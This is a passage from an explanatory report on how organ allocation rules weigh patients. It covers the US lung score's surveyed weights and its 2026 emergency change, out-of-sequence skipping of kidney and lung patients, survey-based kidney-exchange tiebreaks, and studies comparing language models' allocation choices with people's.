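But publication did not lead to quick corrections. In 2015, three years before the TBS came into use, a patient group warned through official channels that a five-year limit would undervalue the lives of younger patients. The service went ahead with the limit, and discussed it in a 2024 evaluation without mentioning its effect on younger patients, according to Narayanan and colleagues.

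## US organ allocation: surveyed weights, skipped patients and an emergency change

The UK's liver score contains one main value judgment, about how many years of survival to count. The US lung score contains many more, because it gives each attribute a weight. The OPTN introduced this Composite Allocation Score in 2023. It chose the weights after analysing its old rules, surveying the transplant community and simulating the results, so the score is an official rule that partly rests on learned preferences. By then, the staff who offer organs to patients were increasingly skipping people on the official lists. In 2026 the OPTN changed the lung weights to try to reduce the skipping.

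### How the lung score got its weights

The new score removed the hard boundary at 250 nautical miles, the first of several distance circles in the old rules. For each lung offer, a patient can now earn up to 100 points.

| Attribute | Points available in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Low chance of surviving the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 |
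| Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | 15 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 |
| Placement efficiency, meaning a short distance from the donor hospital | 10 |

To set these weights, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the system under contract, first measured how much the old rules had valued each attribute. The researcher Darren Stewart explains this revealed preference analysis in UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*. The model compared the characteristics of the patient ranked first on a match run with those of everyone below, then did the same for each patient down the list.

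A standard way to do this extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole lists. The chance that a patient comes next is that patient's score divided by the total score of everyone not yet ranked. If patients A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 1, the chance of the order A, B, C is

4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%

Each patient's score depends on their attributes and the weight of each. Software searches for the weights that make the actual rankings most likely.

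UNOS had data from more than 6,000 match runs, each listing thousands of candidates. Its simple formula was 80% to 90% correlated with the real rankings. Distance had the most influence on a patient's ranking, followed by the old medical score, being a child and blood type. James Alcorn, a policy strategist at UNOS, says many people were shocked by how much distance counted. They knew it mattered, but nobody had measured how much before.

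Copying these weights into the new score would have kept the preference for nearby patients that the score was supposed to reduce. The analysis instead served as a baseline for debate. In 2020, the OPTN then surveyed the transplant community, including the families of patients and donors, about what the weights should be. The survey used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare goals two at a time and judge how much more important one is than the other. Suppose someone thinks medical urgency is twice as important as survival after a transplant and four times as important as a short journey. If their answers are consistent, the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%.

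Respondents to this survey compared goals, whereas participants in laboratory studies of kidney preferences chose between patients. Someone can easily say that urgency matters twice as much as distance without knowing who would miss out on a lung as a result. Oregon adopted its survey weights before seeing the ranking they produced. The OPTN avoided this mistake by first simulating the effects of different weights.

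Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation*, tested six sets of weights on patients who were waiting for lungs in 2018 and 2019. They gave placement efficiency 10%, 15% or 20% of the score. They also varied whether survival without a transplant counted the same as survival afterwards, or twice as much. Under the old rules, 435 patients died waiting in the simulation. The new scores gave these results:

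| Weight on placement efficiency | Deaths with equal survival weights | Deaths when survival without a transplant counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

The number of transplants rose only slightly, from 5,056 under the old rules to between 5,064 and 5,102 under the new ones. The fall in deaths therefore came almost entirely from giving lungs to different people. Patients with blood type O, who can safely receive lungs only from type O donors, got transplants considerably faster. Deaths among shorter patients fell by nearly half. The share of lungs going to people aged 65 or over fell from 36% to between 30% and 33%, but fewer of them died waiting.

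The OPTN adopted weights that led to 260 deaths on the waiting list over two years in the simulation, 29 more than the 231 under another set. The adopted weights count survival on the waiting list and survival after a transplant equally, which sends more lungs to people who should live longest after a transplant. The simulation could not show whether that benefit justified the additional deaths. Predicted survival two years after a transplant was similar under all six sets of weights for most groups, so most of the benefit would have to come later.

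A committee that has to simulate each set of weights can consider only a limited number. UNOS also worked with the Operations Research Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Theodore Papalexopoulos and colleagues used machine learning to speed up the search. They trained models on the results of simulated policies to estimate quickly what a new set of weights would do. An optimiser could then look for weights that kept deaths low while limiting travel, for example. People still had to decide which results mattered and what limits to set.

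Early results from real patients broadly agree with the simulations. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* reports higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new score, with no drop in short-term survival after transplant. It also reports that patients with blood type O remain at a disadvantage, that lungs travel further, and that more organs go to patients out of turn.

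### Skipping patients on the match run

A better score helps patients only if staff follow the list it produces. Regional organ procurement organisations recover organs from donors and offer them, through transplant centres, to patients in the order of each match run. In allocation out of sequence, staff depart from this order and offer the organ to a centre they expect to accept it. That centre can then choose any of its own patients, whatever their rank, as Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*. The skipped centres may never learn that a kidney was available for one of their patients.

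According to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring*, the share of transplanted organs allocated out of sequence rose from about 1 in 45 in 2018 to nearly 1 in 5 in 2024. Procurement organisations were recovering more organs that are hard to place, and centres often turned down organs of a kind they had said they would accept. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions on patient survival* mentions two further explanations for kidneys. The OPTN began using distance circles to allocate kidneys in 2021, and at about the same time the government changed how it measured procurement organisations' performance. Yu and colleagues say the new measures hold these organisations accountable for how many of their organs are transplanted.

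Defenders of skipping say it saves organs. A kidney deteriorates while staff wait for one centre after another to refuse it, and may become unusable. *Fixing a Mismatch*, which argues for matching kidneys to patients by age, says skipping makes moral sense when used properly because it rescues kidneys at risk and shortens waiting times. Skipping may not harm everyone who loses an offer, since a healthier patient near the top of the list might benefit from waiting for a better kidney, while someone further down needs this one now.

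Yu and colleagues examined this defence by comparing kidneys from the same donor. Most donors provide two, normally with the same age and medical history. The researchers identified 4,313 pairs from 2020 to 2024 in which one kidney was allocated in the official order and the other out of sequence. Because a patient received the first kidney through the normal process, the donor's poor health is unlikely to explain why staff stopped following the list for the second.

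| Recipients | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median place on the match run | 9 | 462 |
| Median time on dialysis, for those who had needed it | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Had a transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Had private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Median time the kidney spent in cold storage | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |

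The people who received kidneys because others were skipped had spent less time on dialysis. They were more likely to be white, male and privately insured, and to have a college degree. The kidneys worked about as well in both groups, and there was no significant difference in how long patients survived.

Staff also began skipping patients much earlier in the list. Across all kidneys placed out of sequence, the median position at which skipping began was 466 in 2020 and 29 in 2024. In 2024, only 14.8% of the second kidneys in these pairs went to the centre that had just accepted the donor's other kidney, although that centre was the obvious choice if the aim was to find a willing one quickly. The second kidneys also generally travelled further than the first.

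This is strong evidence that staff often skipped patients when the donor's health gave them no need to, but the second kidney may not always have been as easy to place. One kidney may have an injury or an unusual blood vessel that the national data do not record. About 58% of the kidneys placed out of sequence were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant. A centre may also hesitate to take two kidneys from a donor it has doubts about. The study includes only transplanted kidneys, so it cannot show how many would have gone to waste if staff had kept to the list.

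National figures provide little evidence that skipping has reduced waste overall. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), a law firm's summary of research in JAMA Internal Medicine, reports that out-of-sequence transplants rose from 2% of deceased-donor transplants in 2020 to 16% in 2023. The proportion of kidneys left unused rose by 6.8% over the same period. But procurement organisations were also recovering more kidneys of doubtful quality, which could have increased both skipping and waste, and waste might have risen even more without skipping.

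A fairer test would estimate each kidney's risk of going unused as of the moment staff departed from the official order. *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys* (Guan, Studnia and colleagues, 2026) presents models that predict this risk as offers proceed, developed to assess current practice. An AI planner could use such a prediction to decide when an exception is justified. It would follow the official order until the risk passed a published threshold, and record the estimate whenever it made an exception.

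Staff also skip patients waiting for lungs. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, associate the practice with medically complex lungs going to patients who needed them less urgently. This fits the defence better than the kidney pairs do, since such lungs are presumably harder to place. But giving them to less urgent patients conflicts with the purpose of a score that gives a quarter of its points for urgency.

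A planner that learned from completed transplants would also learn to skip patients. In 2024, 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors went out of sequence, so more than a fifth of its training examples would present departures from the official order as correct. It could learn to favor patients with private insurance, or with a characteristic correlated with it, although the official rule does not consider insurance. Training on the match runs would avoid this, but the OPTN's software already computes those exactly.

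### Free-text codes and federal oversight

When staff pass over a patient, they enter a code for the reason. Several codes, such as 863, "Offer not made due to expedited placement attempt", clearly indicate an out-of-sequence placement. But staff can also enter 799, "Other", and type an explanation. Yu and colleagues searched these explanations for terms such as "expedited", "aggressive" and "open offer". They found about 1.06 million skipped offers in addition to the about 14 million under the standard codes. Counting only the standard codes would have missed about 7% of the total.

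The real total is probably higher, because in one practice the centre that accepts a kidney must also enter refusals for the patients ranked above the one it chose. These look the same in the data as ordinary refusals. A default with recorded exceptions depends on good records, and here the people making the exceptions could largely decide how to describe them.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, has been working with it on the problem since August 2024. At HRSA's direction, the OPTN published a standard definition in *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*. The definition covers any organ offered, accepted or transplanted in a way that departs from the match sequence and is inconsistent with policy. The OPTN also drafted a plan to correct the problem. In October 2025, a public dashboard of out-of-sequence cases was still in development,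 and the OPTN was preparing to require a documented justification for each use of code 799.

The US health department also rejected a common legal defence for out-of-sequence offers, based on a federal rule that allows an organ to go to a different patient if it would otherwise be wasted. It advised the OPTN that this exception gives authority to transplant centres and does not allow procurement organisations to make offers out of sequence. Even a centre can rely on it only when the organ would really go to waste.

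The official rule could also include a faster route for some organs. The OPTN (2026) summary of an April board meeting outlines proposed criteria for identifying kidneys that need quick placement for clinical or practical reasons. Separating these from ordinary kidneys would also make it easier to see when staff had skipped someone without a good reason. *Fixing a Mismatch* suggests a similar route for older kidneys, which would go quickly to older patients nearby. Both proposals would let a planner treat the rule as binding and still keep organs from going unused. However, the OPTN had not finished the work by April, and several parts of its wider plan were on hold.

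The same board summary describes a new definition of an organ offer that requires an electronic record. Until then, the system had consistently tracked only organs that someone eventually received. The summary also reports that skipping had decreased since 2025, which the board attributed to closer oversight.

### The case for changing the lung score

HRSA linked the skipping of lung patients to the new score in October 2025, when its early analysis found that out-of-sequence placements had risen along with the score's introduction in 2023. Because the score does not use the old circles, patients near the top of a match run are now spread across more transplant centres. According to the OPTN (2025) summary of a lung committee meeting that month, patients in the first 25 positions typically came from about 8 centres under the old rules and 15 under the new ones.

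The search can take longer when more centres are involved. A representative of a procurement organisation told the committee that the first patient's centre has an hour to answer and each later one has 30 minutes, so reaching the twentieth place can take more than 11 hours. Staff also have to work through the heart list first. HRSA thought staff might be avoiding these delays by sending lungs to centres that were likely to accept. Giving nearby patients more points should shorten journeys and put fewer centres near the top of the list, making the official order easier to follow.

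HRSA had some evidence for this view. Its representative told the committee in November that compliance had fallen where the score had most changed allocation, particularly in the Northeast and Midwest, but not in the West. HRSA was also worried about fairness. It estimated that out-of-sequence placements across all organs had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list, and said the resulting legal costs were taking funds away from patients.

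The committee was not convinced that distance was the problem. Most of the skipping happened early on the match run, before staff could have contacted many centres. A few procurement organisations were responsible for most cases, which suggested dealing with those organisations directly. Several members also wanted staff to offer an organ to a batch of patients at once, which would save time without changing anyone's rank. Other improvements the committee had designed were already waiting for federal approval, including better filters to stop centres getting offers they would never accept.

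By November, the skipping of lung patients had also fallen for two months without any change to the score. Committee members wanted another three to six months of data, but the board had asked for a proposal in time for its 20 November meeting, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of a special committee meeting.

On 17 November, all 12 members who voted recommended leaving the score alone while they monitored the trend. The vice chair then asked for a second choice in case the board insisted on acting. The committee had three options, and the OPTN (2025) summary gives these results from simulations:

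| Distance scale | Weight on placement | Centres in the first 25 places (16 at the time) | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points drop to 50% between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| Points drop to 25% between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 15% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| Full points up to 100 nautical miles, then a drop to 25% between 400 and 1,000 | 10% | 15 | More noticeable rise |

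All three options would have shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles. Nine committee members chose the 15% option, which seemed to disadvantage children least, and three abstained. The board adopted this option as an emergency action on 20 November, by 30 votes to 2. Critics are right that the board overrode unanimous advice, though it chose the version the committee considered least harmful.

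According to the OPTN (2025) summary of the board meeting, members chose not to wait because they were unsure whether the recent improvement would last or had happened only because staff knew they were being watched. Another reason was that the OPTN plans to move other organs to similar scores. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* (Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rise in skipping had halted work on the kidney scores.

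### What the new weights do

The change took effect on 7 May 2026. Placement efficiency now earns up to 15 points, and the other attributes share 85 points instead of 90. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* shows that the points for each of the other attributes fell in proportion, so the points for being a child went from 20 to 18.9. Extra points that the Lung Review Board had approved for individual patients fell too.

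This can reverse the order of two patients. In a hypothetical case, patient A has a stronger medical claim, while patient B's hospital is closer to the donor.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Other attributes, old weights | 40 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
| Placement, old weights | 3 of 10 | 6.5 of 10 |
| **Old total** | **43** | **42.5** |
| Other attributes, new weights | 37.78 of 85 | 34 of 85 |
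| Placement, new weights | 4.5 of 15 | 9.75 of 15 |
| **New total** | **42.28** | **43.75** |

B now gets the lungs, although neither patient's health or hospital has changed. The order reverses once placement counts for more than about 11.3% of the score. Distance now matters about 59% more relative to everything else, because its weight grew by half while the other weights shrank.

The example assumes that each patient keeps the same fraction of the placement points. But the OPTN also replaced its separate travel and proximity scales with a single distance scale, as it confirms in *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. The new scale falls more steeply at long distances, so patients far from a donor could lose more points than they would from the change in weights alone.

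A planner that read its weights from the official policy would have switched from A to B on 7 May, while one trained on earlier lung rankings would have kept choosing A. Anyone who thinks the change was a mistake might prefer the second planner in this case, but it would have kept choosing A only because its training data predated the change, and it would be just as slow to follow a correction.

The new score probably makes the list only a little easier to follow. The number of centres in the first 25 places had roughly doubled, from 8 to 15 or 16, and the new score reduced it to 14 in the simulation. If having too many centres causes skipping, most of the cause remains. The OPTN acknowledges that the change will not fully solve the problem. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses data for the system, warned that the change could even increase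 skipping, because centres would try to make up for the access that their short patients and those with blood type O had lost.

The modelled harm is also small. In simulations by Valapour and colleagues, raising the weight on placement from 10% to 15% with equal survival weights added 9 deaths over two years. That is only a rough guide to the 2026 change, because they took the extra weight entirely from the two survival attributes and used a different distance scale. HRSA pointed out that about 15% of lungs had gone out of sequence in 2024, so the committee's simulations might not match practice. The criticism is fair, but it makes the modelled benefits as uncertain as the modelled deaths.

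An increase of this size would be very hard to detect. HRSA told the committee that data on the effects of a change would take about two months to arrive. That may be long enough to see whether staff are skipping fewer patients, but 9 deaths in two years averages less than one every two months. The registry's representative also noted that patients who wait longer may survive to get a transplant but be much sicker by then, which a count of deaths would not show.

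### Objections and a change of mind

The strongest opposition has come from places far from most donors. In a comment published with the policy update, fourteen directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington State asked the OPTN to withdraw the change. They cite a May 2026 analysis by Valapour and colleagues, which found that West Coast centres already had about 30% fewer available donors than Midwest centres after adjustment. With the new settings, availability fell in every region and the gap between the best- and worst-placed centres more than doubled, although the 2023 score was meant to reduce such differences.

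Patients and relatives have raised similar concerns. Patricia Wagner, who had a double lung transplant in 1999 at a hospital at least four hours' drive from home, fears that people who live far from a large medical centre will wait longer. A sicker patient in a remote area can get the extra points only by joining the list at a different hospital, which is easier for someone with money.

Many objections concern the process. The board used an emergency procedure to make the change before inviting public comment. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, complains on its campaign page *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) that the board offered no clinical evidence of an emergency and planned to fix any problems afterwards. It reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also criticised the evidence and the use of the emergency procedure. It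 is hard to see why the decision could not wait, since skipping was already falling and the new weights took more than five months to come into force, about as long as the committee had wanted to monitor the trend.

Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution but commented in a personal capacity, first criticised the change and then partly defended it. Sinha now thinks the reduction in medical points matters little in itself, because the medical attributes keep the same weights relative to one another. Sinha also suggests that more weight on distance might discourage centres from keeping patients on the list until they are extremely ill, and that deaths could rise at first but years of life might increase later. This argument is plausible but speculative, and it does not help patient A in the example, who loses to B because medical attributes as a whole count for less.

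Sinha also suggested counting three or four years of survival after a transplant instead of five, to improve access for older patients. In the UK liver score, a five-year limit favours older patients, because the limit's effect depends on the rest of the formula.

Public comment closed on 3 July 2026. The emergency change expires in May 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the board adopts or replaces it. A further fall in skipping would not be enough to justify keeping the change, because skipping was already falling before it took effect. The board would learn more by comparing regions where the new weights changed the match runs a lot with regions where they changed them very little. If skipping fell equally in both, closer oversight would be the likelier cause, and the OPTN could restore the old weights without losing the improvement.

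## Kidney allocation by learned moral preferences

The OPTN's survey helped a committee choose the weights in a published lung score. Freedman and colleagues used survey answers more directly, feeding them into an algorithm that decides who gets a kidney transplant. They tested it only in simulation, but it is the closest thing to an organ allocator that uses learned preferences.

The algorithm works within a kidney exchange, which helps patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. If Ann's donor can give to Bob and Bob's donor can give to Ann, the two pairs swap. Loops of three or four pairs are also possible, but surgeons have to do all the operations in a loop at once, because otherwise a donor could back out after their own patient received a kidney. Software searches the pool for the combination of loops that gives the most transplants.

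Two combinations of swaps can give the same number of transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, while two other patients have type B and type A donors. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so one type B patient will not get a kidney. If the software treats all patients equally, the choice between them depends on technical details of the search. Many exchanges instead use weights set by a committee, often through an opaque process. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use people's moral judgments to break such ties.

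### From survey answers to scores

The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. Eighty people said age ought to count, 53 named habits that affect health, such as diet and drug use, and 44 named general health problems. Only 18 named dependents. They kept the top three attributes.

Answers to an open question like this reflect what comes to mind as well as what people value. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably increased how often participants mentioned it. Dependents were not on the list, yet participants in later surveys generally favoured the patient with more dependents when they were told how many each patient had.

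The researchers then gave each attribute two values, making eight patient profiles. Another 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs, for 8,092 choices in total. They took seven minutes on average, or no more than 15 seconds per choice. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into a score for each profile. The last column below compares each group's chance of a transplant with its chance when the algorithm treats everyone equally.

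| Patient | Score | Chance of a match in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 | Higher |
| Aged 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | Higher |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 | Higher |
| Aged 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | Lower |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | Lower |
| Aged 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | Lower |
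| Aged 70, drank heavily, healthy | 0.011 | Lower |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | Lower |

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model, in which each attribute multiplies a patient's score by a fixed amount. Their published table seems to list several scores beside the wrong profiles, because the scores fit this multiplication only when rearranged. After that correction, being 70 instead of 30 cuts a patient's score to about 9% of what it would otherwise be, heavy drinking cuts it to 13%, and cancer in remission cuts it to 29%. Respondents therefore penalised past drinking more than past cancer, but they had no medical advice about how either affects a transplant. The researchers say that anyone setting real priorities should have such advice.

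### What the tiebreak changed

The algorithm first maximizes the number of transplants, then breaks ties by picking the combination whose recipients have the highest total score. It chooses a loop of three pairs over a loop of two, whoever the patients are, because nobody in the survey had compared saving one person with saving two.

Adding up scores could still produce odd results among combinations of equal size. Suppose two transplants can go either to the highest- and lowest-scoring patients or to two patients from the second row of the table. The first option has the higher total score, 1.003 to 0.472. If the scores fell in equal steps from 1 for the top profile to 0.993 for the bottom one, the second option would win by 1.998 to 1.993. Freedman and colleagues ran simulations with both sets of scores and found very little difference in who got kidneys, so the order of the profiles matters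 much more in practice than the gaps between their scores.

The order strongly affects which patients get matched. The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, assuming that half of the planned transplants would not take place. When the algorithm treated everyone equally, it found matches for about 62% of patients in each profile. When it used the survey scores, it found matches for patients in the top profile nearly twice as often as for those in the bottom one.

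Almost all of this effect was on patients who are hard to match because they have type O blood or their donor has type AB. Other patients had roughly the same chance of getting a kidney under both algorithms. Even a tiebreaker could therefore largely decide whether someone with type O blood gets a kidney.

The guarantee that scores never reduce the number of transplants also applies only to each day's matching. Today's choice affects who is in the pool tomorrow, so a tiebreak could lower the total over several years. In the simulations, though, both algorithms matched about 61.7% of patients overall.

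### Sampling from people who disagree

If 70 of 100 people would choose patient A over patient B, a single set of scores favours A in every tie between them. Rachel Freedman's follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, lets the other 30 people's view decide some ties. It uses the same survey answers to estimate how the importance of age, drinking and cancer varies across the population. Each time a new pair joins the exchange, the algorithm randomly draws one set of weights from that range and uses it to value the patients who could receive the new donor's kidney.

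Freedman compared the methods by each recipient's rank under the weights drawn for that donation, from 1 for the most preferred profile to 8 for the least. The median result over 50 simulations was 3.24 with sampling, 3.66 with the pooled scores and 4.06 with equal treatment. All three methods matched about 62% of patients. Patients with the top profile were almost always matched under the pooled scores, and sampling reduced that advantage.

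The comparison favours sampling because the test uses the same random weights that the sampling algorithm tries to satisfy. Still, it shows that respecting disagreement need not reduce the number of transplants. But sampling also makes a patient's chance depend on whose values the computer happens to draw. Some people will find that fairer than always siding with the majority. Others may prefer an ordinary lottery, which gives each patient the same chance and doesn't need a survey.

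### When people would rather flip a coin

Both algorithms assume that a person who picks patient A over patient B wants A to have the kidney. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested this assumption by letting some participants refuse to choose. They gave 15 kidney cases to two groups. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while the other 62 people could also choose to flip a coin.

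| Answers | Forced to choose | Coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| For the more popular patient | 751 | 581 |
| For the less popular patient | 149 | 74 |
| Flip a coin | – | 275 |

People who could flip a coin did so in about 30% of their answers. Neither ignoring these coin flips nor counting each as half a vote for each patient reproduced the choices people made when they had to pick a patient. The more popular patient got 83% of those forced choices, compared with 89% when coin flips were ignored and 77% when they were split. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant.

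In one example from the study, two patients are identical except that A has three drinks a week and B has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to A, but when they could flip a coin instead, most preferred to do that. A model trained on the forced choices would predict them very well and give A the kidney in nearly every such case, even though most people would rather not let one drink a week decide.

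People also choose to flip a coin for different reasons. In a second study, with 132 people in each group, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations, such as the patients being too similar or both being highly deserving, and found that none fitted everyone. A coin flip therefore doesn't reliably mean that someone sees two patients as equal, and a planner would have to determine why the person chose it.

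### When people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout to make the cases harder to recognise. In the larger of the two studies, people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time when one patient had a clear advantage, but 10% to 18% of the time on average in controversial cases. This is substantial inconsistency, because even someone who chose each patient equally often would depart from their usual answer only 50% of the time.

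Careless clicking is unlikely to explain much of it. In the larger study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions each. Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to consider fewer attributes as the sessions went on, while others varied without any obvious pattern. Models' error rates were 5% to 16% higher for inconsistent participants than for consistent ones.

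How to treat a changed answer depends on why the participant changed it. If they thought harder about dependents and gave them more weight, the later answer probably deserves more respect, but if they were tired, the earlier answer may deserve more. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a list of choices, and Keswani and colleagues want elicitation methods that distinguish them.

Changes in people's answers over time are a smaller problem for a pooled ranking than for a model of one person. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour A today. If nine of them switch to B next week and nine B supporters switch to A, 18% have changed their answers but A still has 60 supporters. Random changes tend to cancel out like this, but changes in the same direction do not, and researchers cannot tell from a single-day survey which kind it has missed.

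For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about their reasoning. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. Six lacked confidence in some of their decisions and said more information about a patient might change them.

Ten of the 20 used thresholds or similar rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. For example, someone might ignore drinking up to two drinks a day but object strongly to anything above that. A weighted sum treats the step from zero drinks to two the same as the step from two to four, so it will either penalise light drinkers whom this person would excuse or penalise heavy drinkers too little. Software can easily represent a threshold once somebody knows it is there, and an interview can reveal one faster than hundreds of pairwise choices.

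### Language models on the same cases

A developer could skip the survey and ask a language model, which has already learned from much human writing. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the cases from these earlier studies. In one experiment, each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times, about patients who differed in age, drinking and dependents. The table shows how often answers differed from the majority choice of their group. A model's group is its own 60 runs.

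| Respondent | Answers against the group's majority |
|---|---|
| People | 17.31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.57% |
| GPT-4o | 2.98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.02% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24% |

Dickerson and colleagues argue that comparing many people with one model is fair because a hospital would probably put the same question to a single model repeatedly, so patients would be affected by how much that model's answers vary. A question that divides people would get almost the same answer from the model every time.

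The models usually agreed with people about age and drinking, but often disagreed about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o's choices could change with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At the default temperature, it always chose a patient with two dependents over an otherwise identical patient with one. It did the same at a lower and a higher temperature when neither patient drank, but when both had two drinks a day, it always chose the patient with one dependent at those two temperatures. A model's consistent answer can therefore depend on a technical setting that has no moral relevance.

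Some models also made no trade-offs. When Dickerson and colleagues tested them on the eight profiles from the kidney-exchange survey, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Many rule-writers try to avoid this kind of lexical ordering. People generally put age first, but sometimes chose a healthy older patient over a younger one with a history of both cancer and heavy drinking.

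The models rarely flipped a coin, even when the researchers offered it as an option. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of them.

Dickerson and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples. They fine-tuned four smaller open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested how well the models predicted 10 more decisions from each person. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, rose from 58% to 77% when people had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when they could flip a coin instead. A simple decision tree, which makes predictions from a short series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% and 64% when trained on the same data, so the language model's broad knowledge of moral argument added little on this task.

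Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip a coin in over 75% of the cases where the person had. A hospital that wanted a model to pass hard cases to a committee could not rely on these coin flips to find them.

### Blame and the random draw

The models that Hosseini and colleagues tested for their August 2026 study did almost the opposite, and usually allocated the kidney at random. The 12 models were:

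- OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash
- Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B

In these cases patients A and B had the same medical prospects, but B had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs before falling ill. Of the human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to A and 3.2% to B, and the rest chose at random. The models chose at random in 82.6% of trials. They also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 compared with 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Some models differed from this pattern. Llama 4 Scout, for example, gave the kidney to A almost every time.

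The wording of the option does not explain the difference from the earlier study. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin", five of the models still chose it 74% of the time, down from 79%. They suggest that models will choose between patients on grounds such as age, but refuse to choose when blame is the only difference. That is plausible, but nearly all the models were also newer, and the researchers did not give them the earlier cases. When each question came in a fresh conversation, rather than after earlier ones, random choices fell from 83% to 64%.

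The models' ratings also depended much more than people's on whether B could have known the risks. When B had no access to that information, the models' average rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 to 2.08 out of seven. People's average rating varied by only 0.41 across the same conditions. The models rated B about as leniently when an AI system had wrongly told B that the habit was safe.

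Five of the models also explained their decisions. In 97% of the cases where they had rated B highly responsible but still chosen at random, they acknowledged that responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This figure comes from simple keyword matching, and the explanations may not reveal what produced the choice. Still, a developer who checked only whether a model judges blame as people do would have wrongly expected it to favour A.

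### From predicting a choice to acting on it

A kidney exchange needs a way to break ties. Scores from a survey have advantages over weights that a committee sets in private, because anyone can read the scores and simulate their effects. Supporters might also argue that the public should decide who comes first, that an accurate model predicts what the public would decide, and that a system acting on the prediction therefore carries out the public's wishes.

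Accuracy alone is not enough to identify those wishes. The fine-tuned Qwen model mispredicted about 23% of forced choices, and the decision tree about 22%. If their errors never overlapped, they would choose different patients in about 46% of cases. The real figure is probably much lower. But wherever the models disagree, they would give the kidney to different people, and their nearly equal accuracy scores could not settle which person should have it.

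Even perfect prediction would not settle how much an extra weekly drink should matter. One model could correctly predict every forced choice and always give the kidney to A. Another could correctly predict the same people's answers when a coin flip is allowed, and usually flip a coin. B's chances would therefore depend on whether the person who wrote the question included the coin flip as an option.

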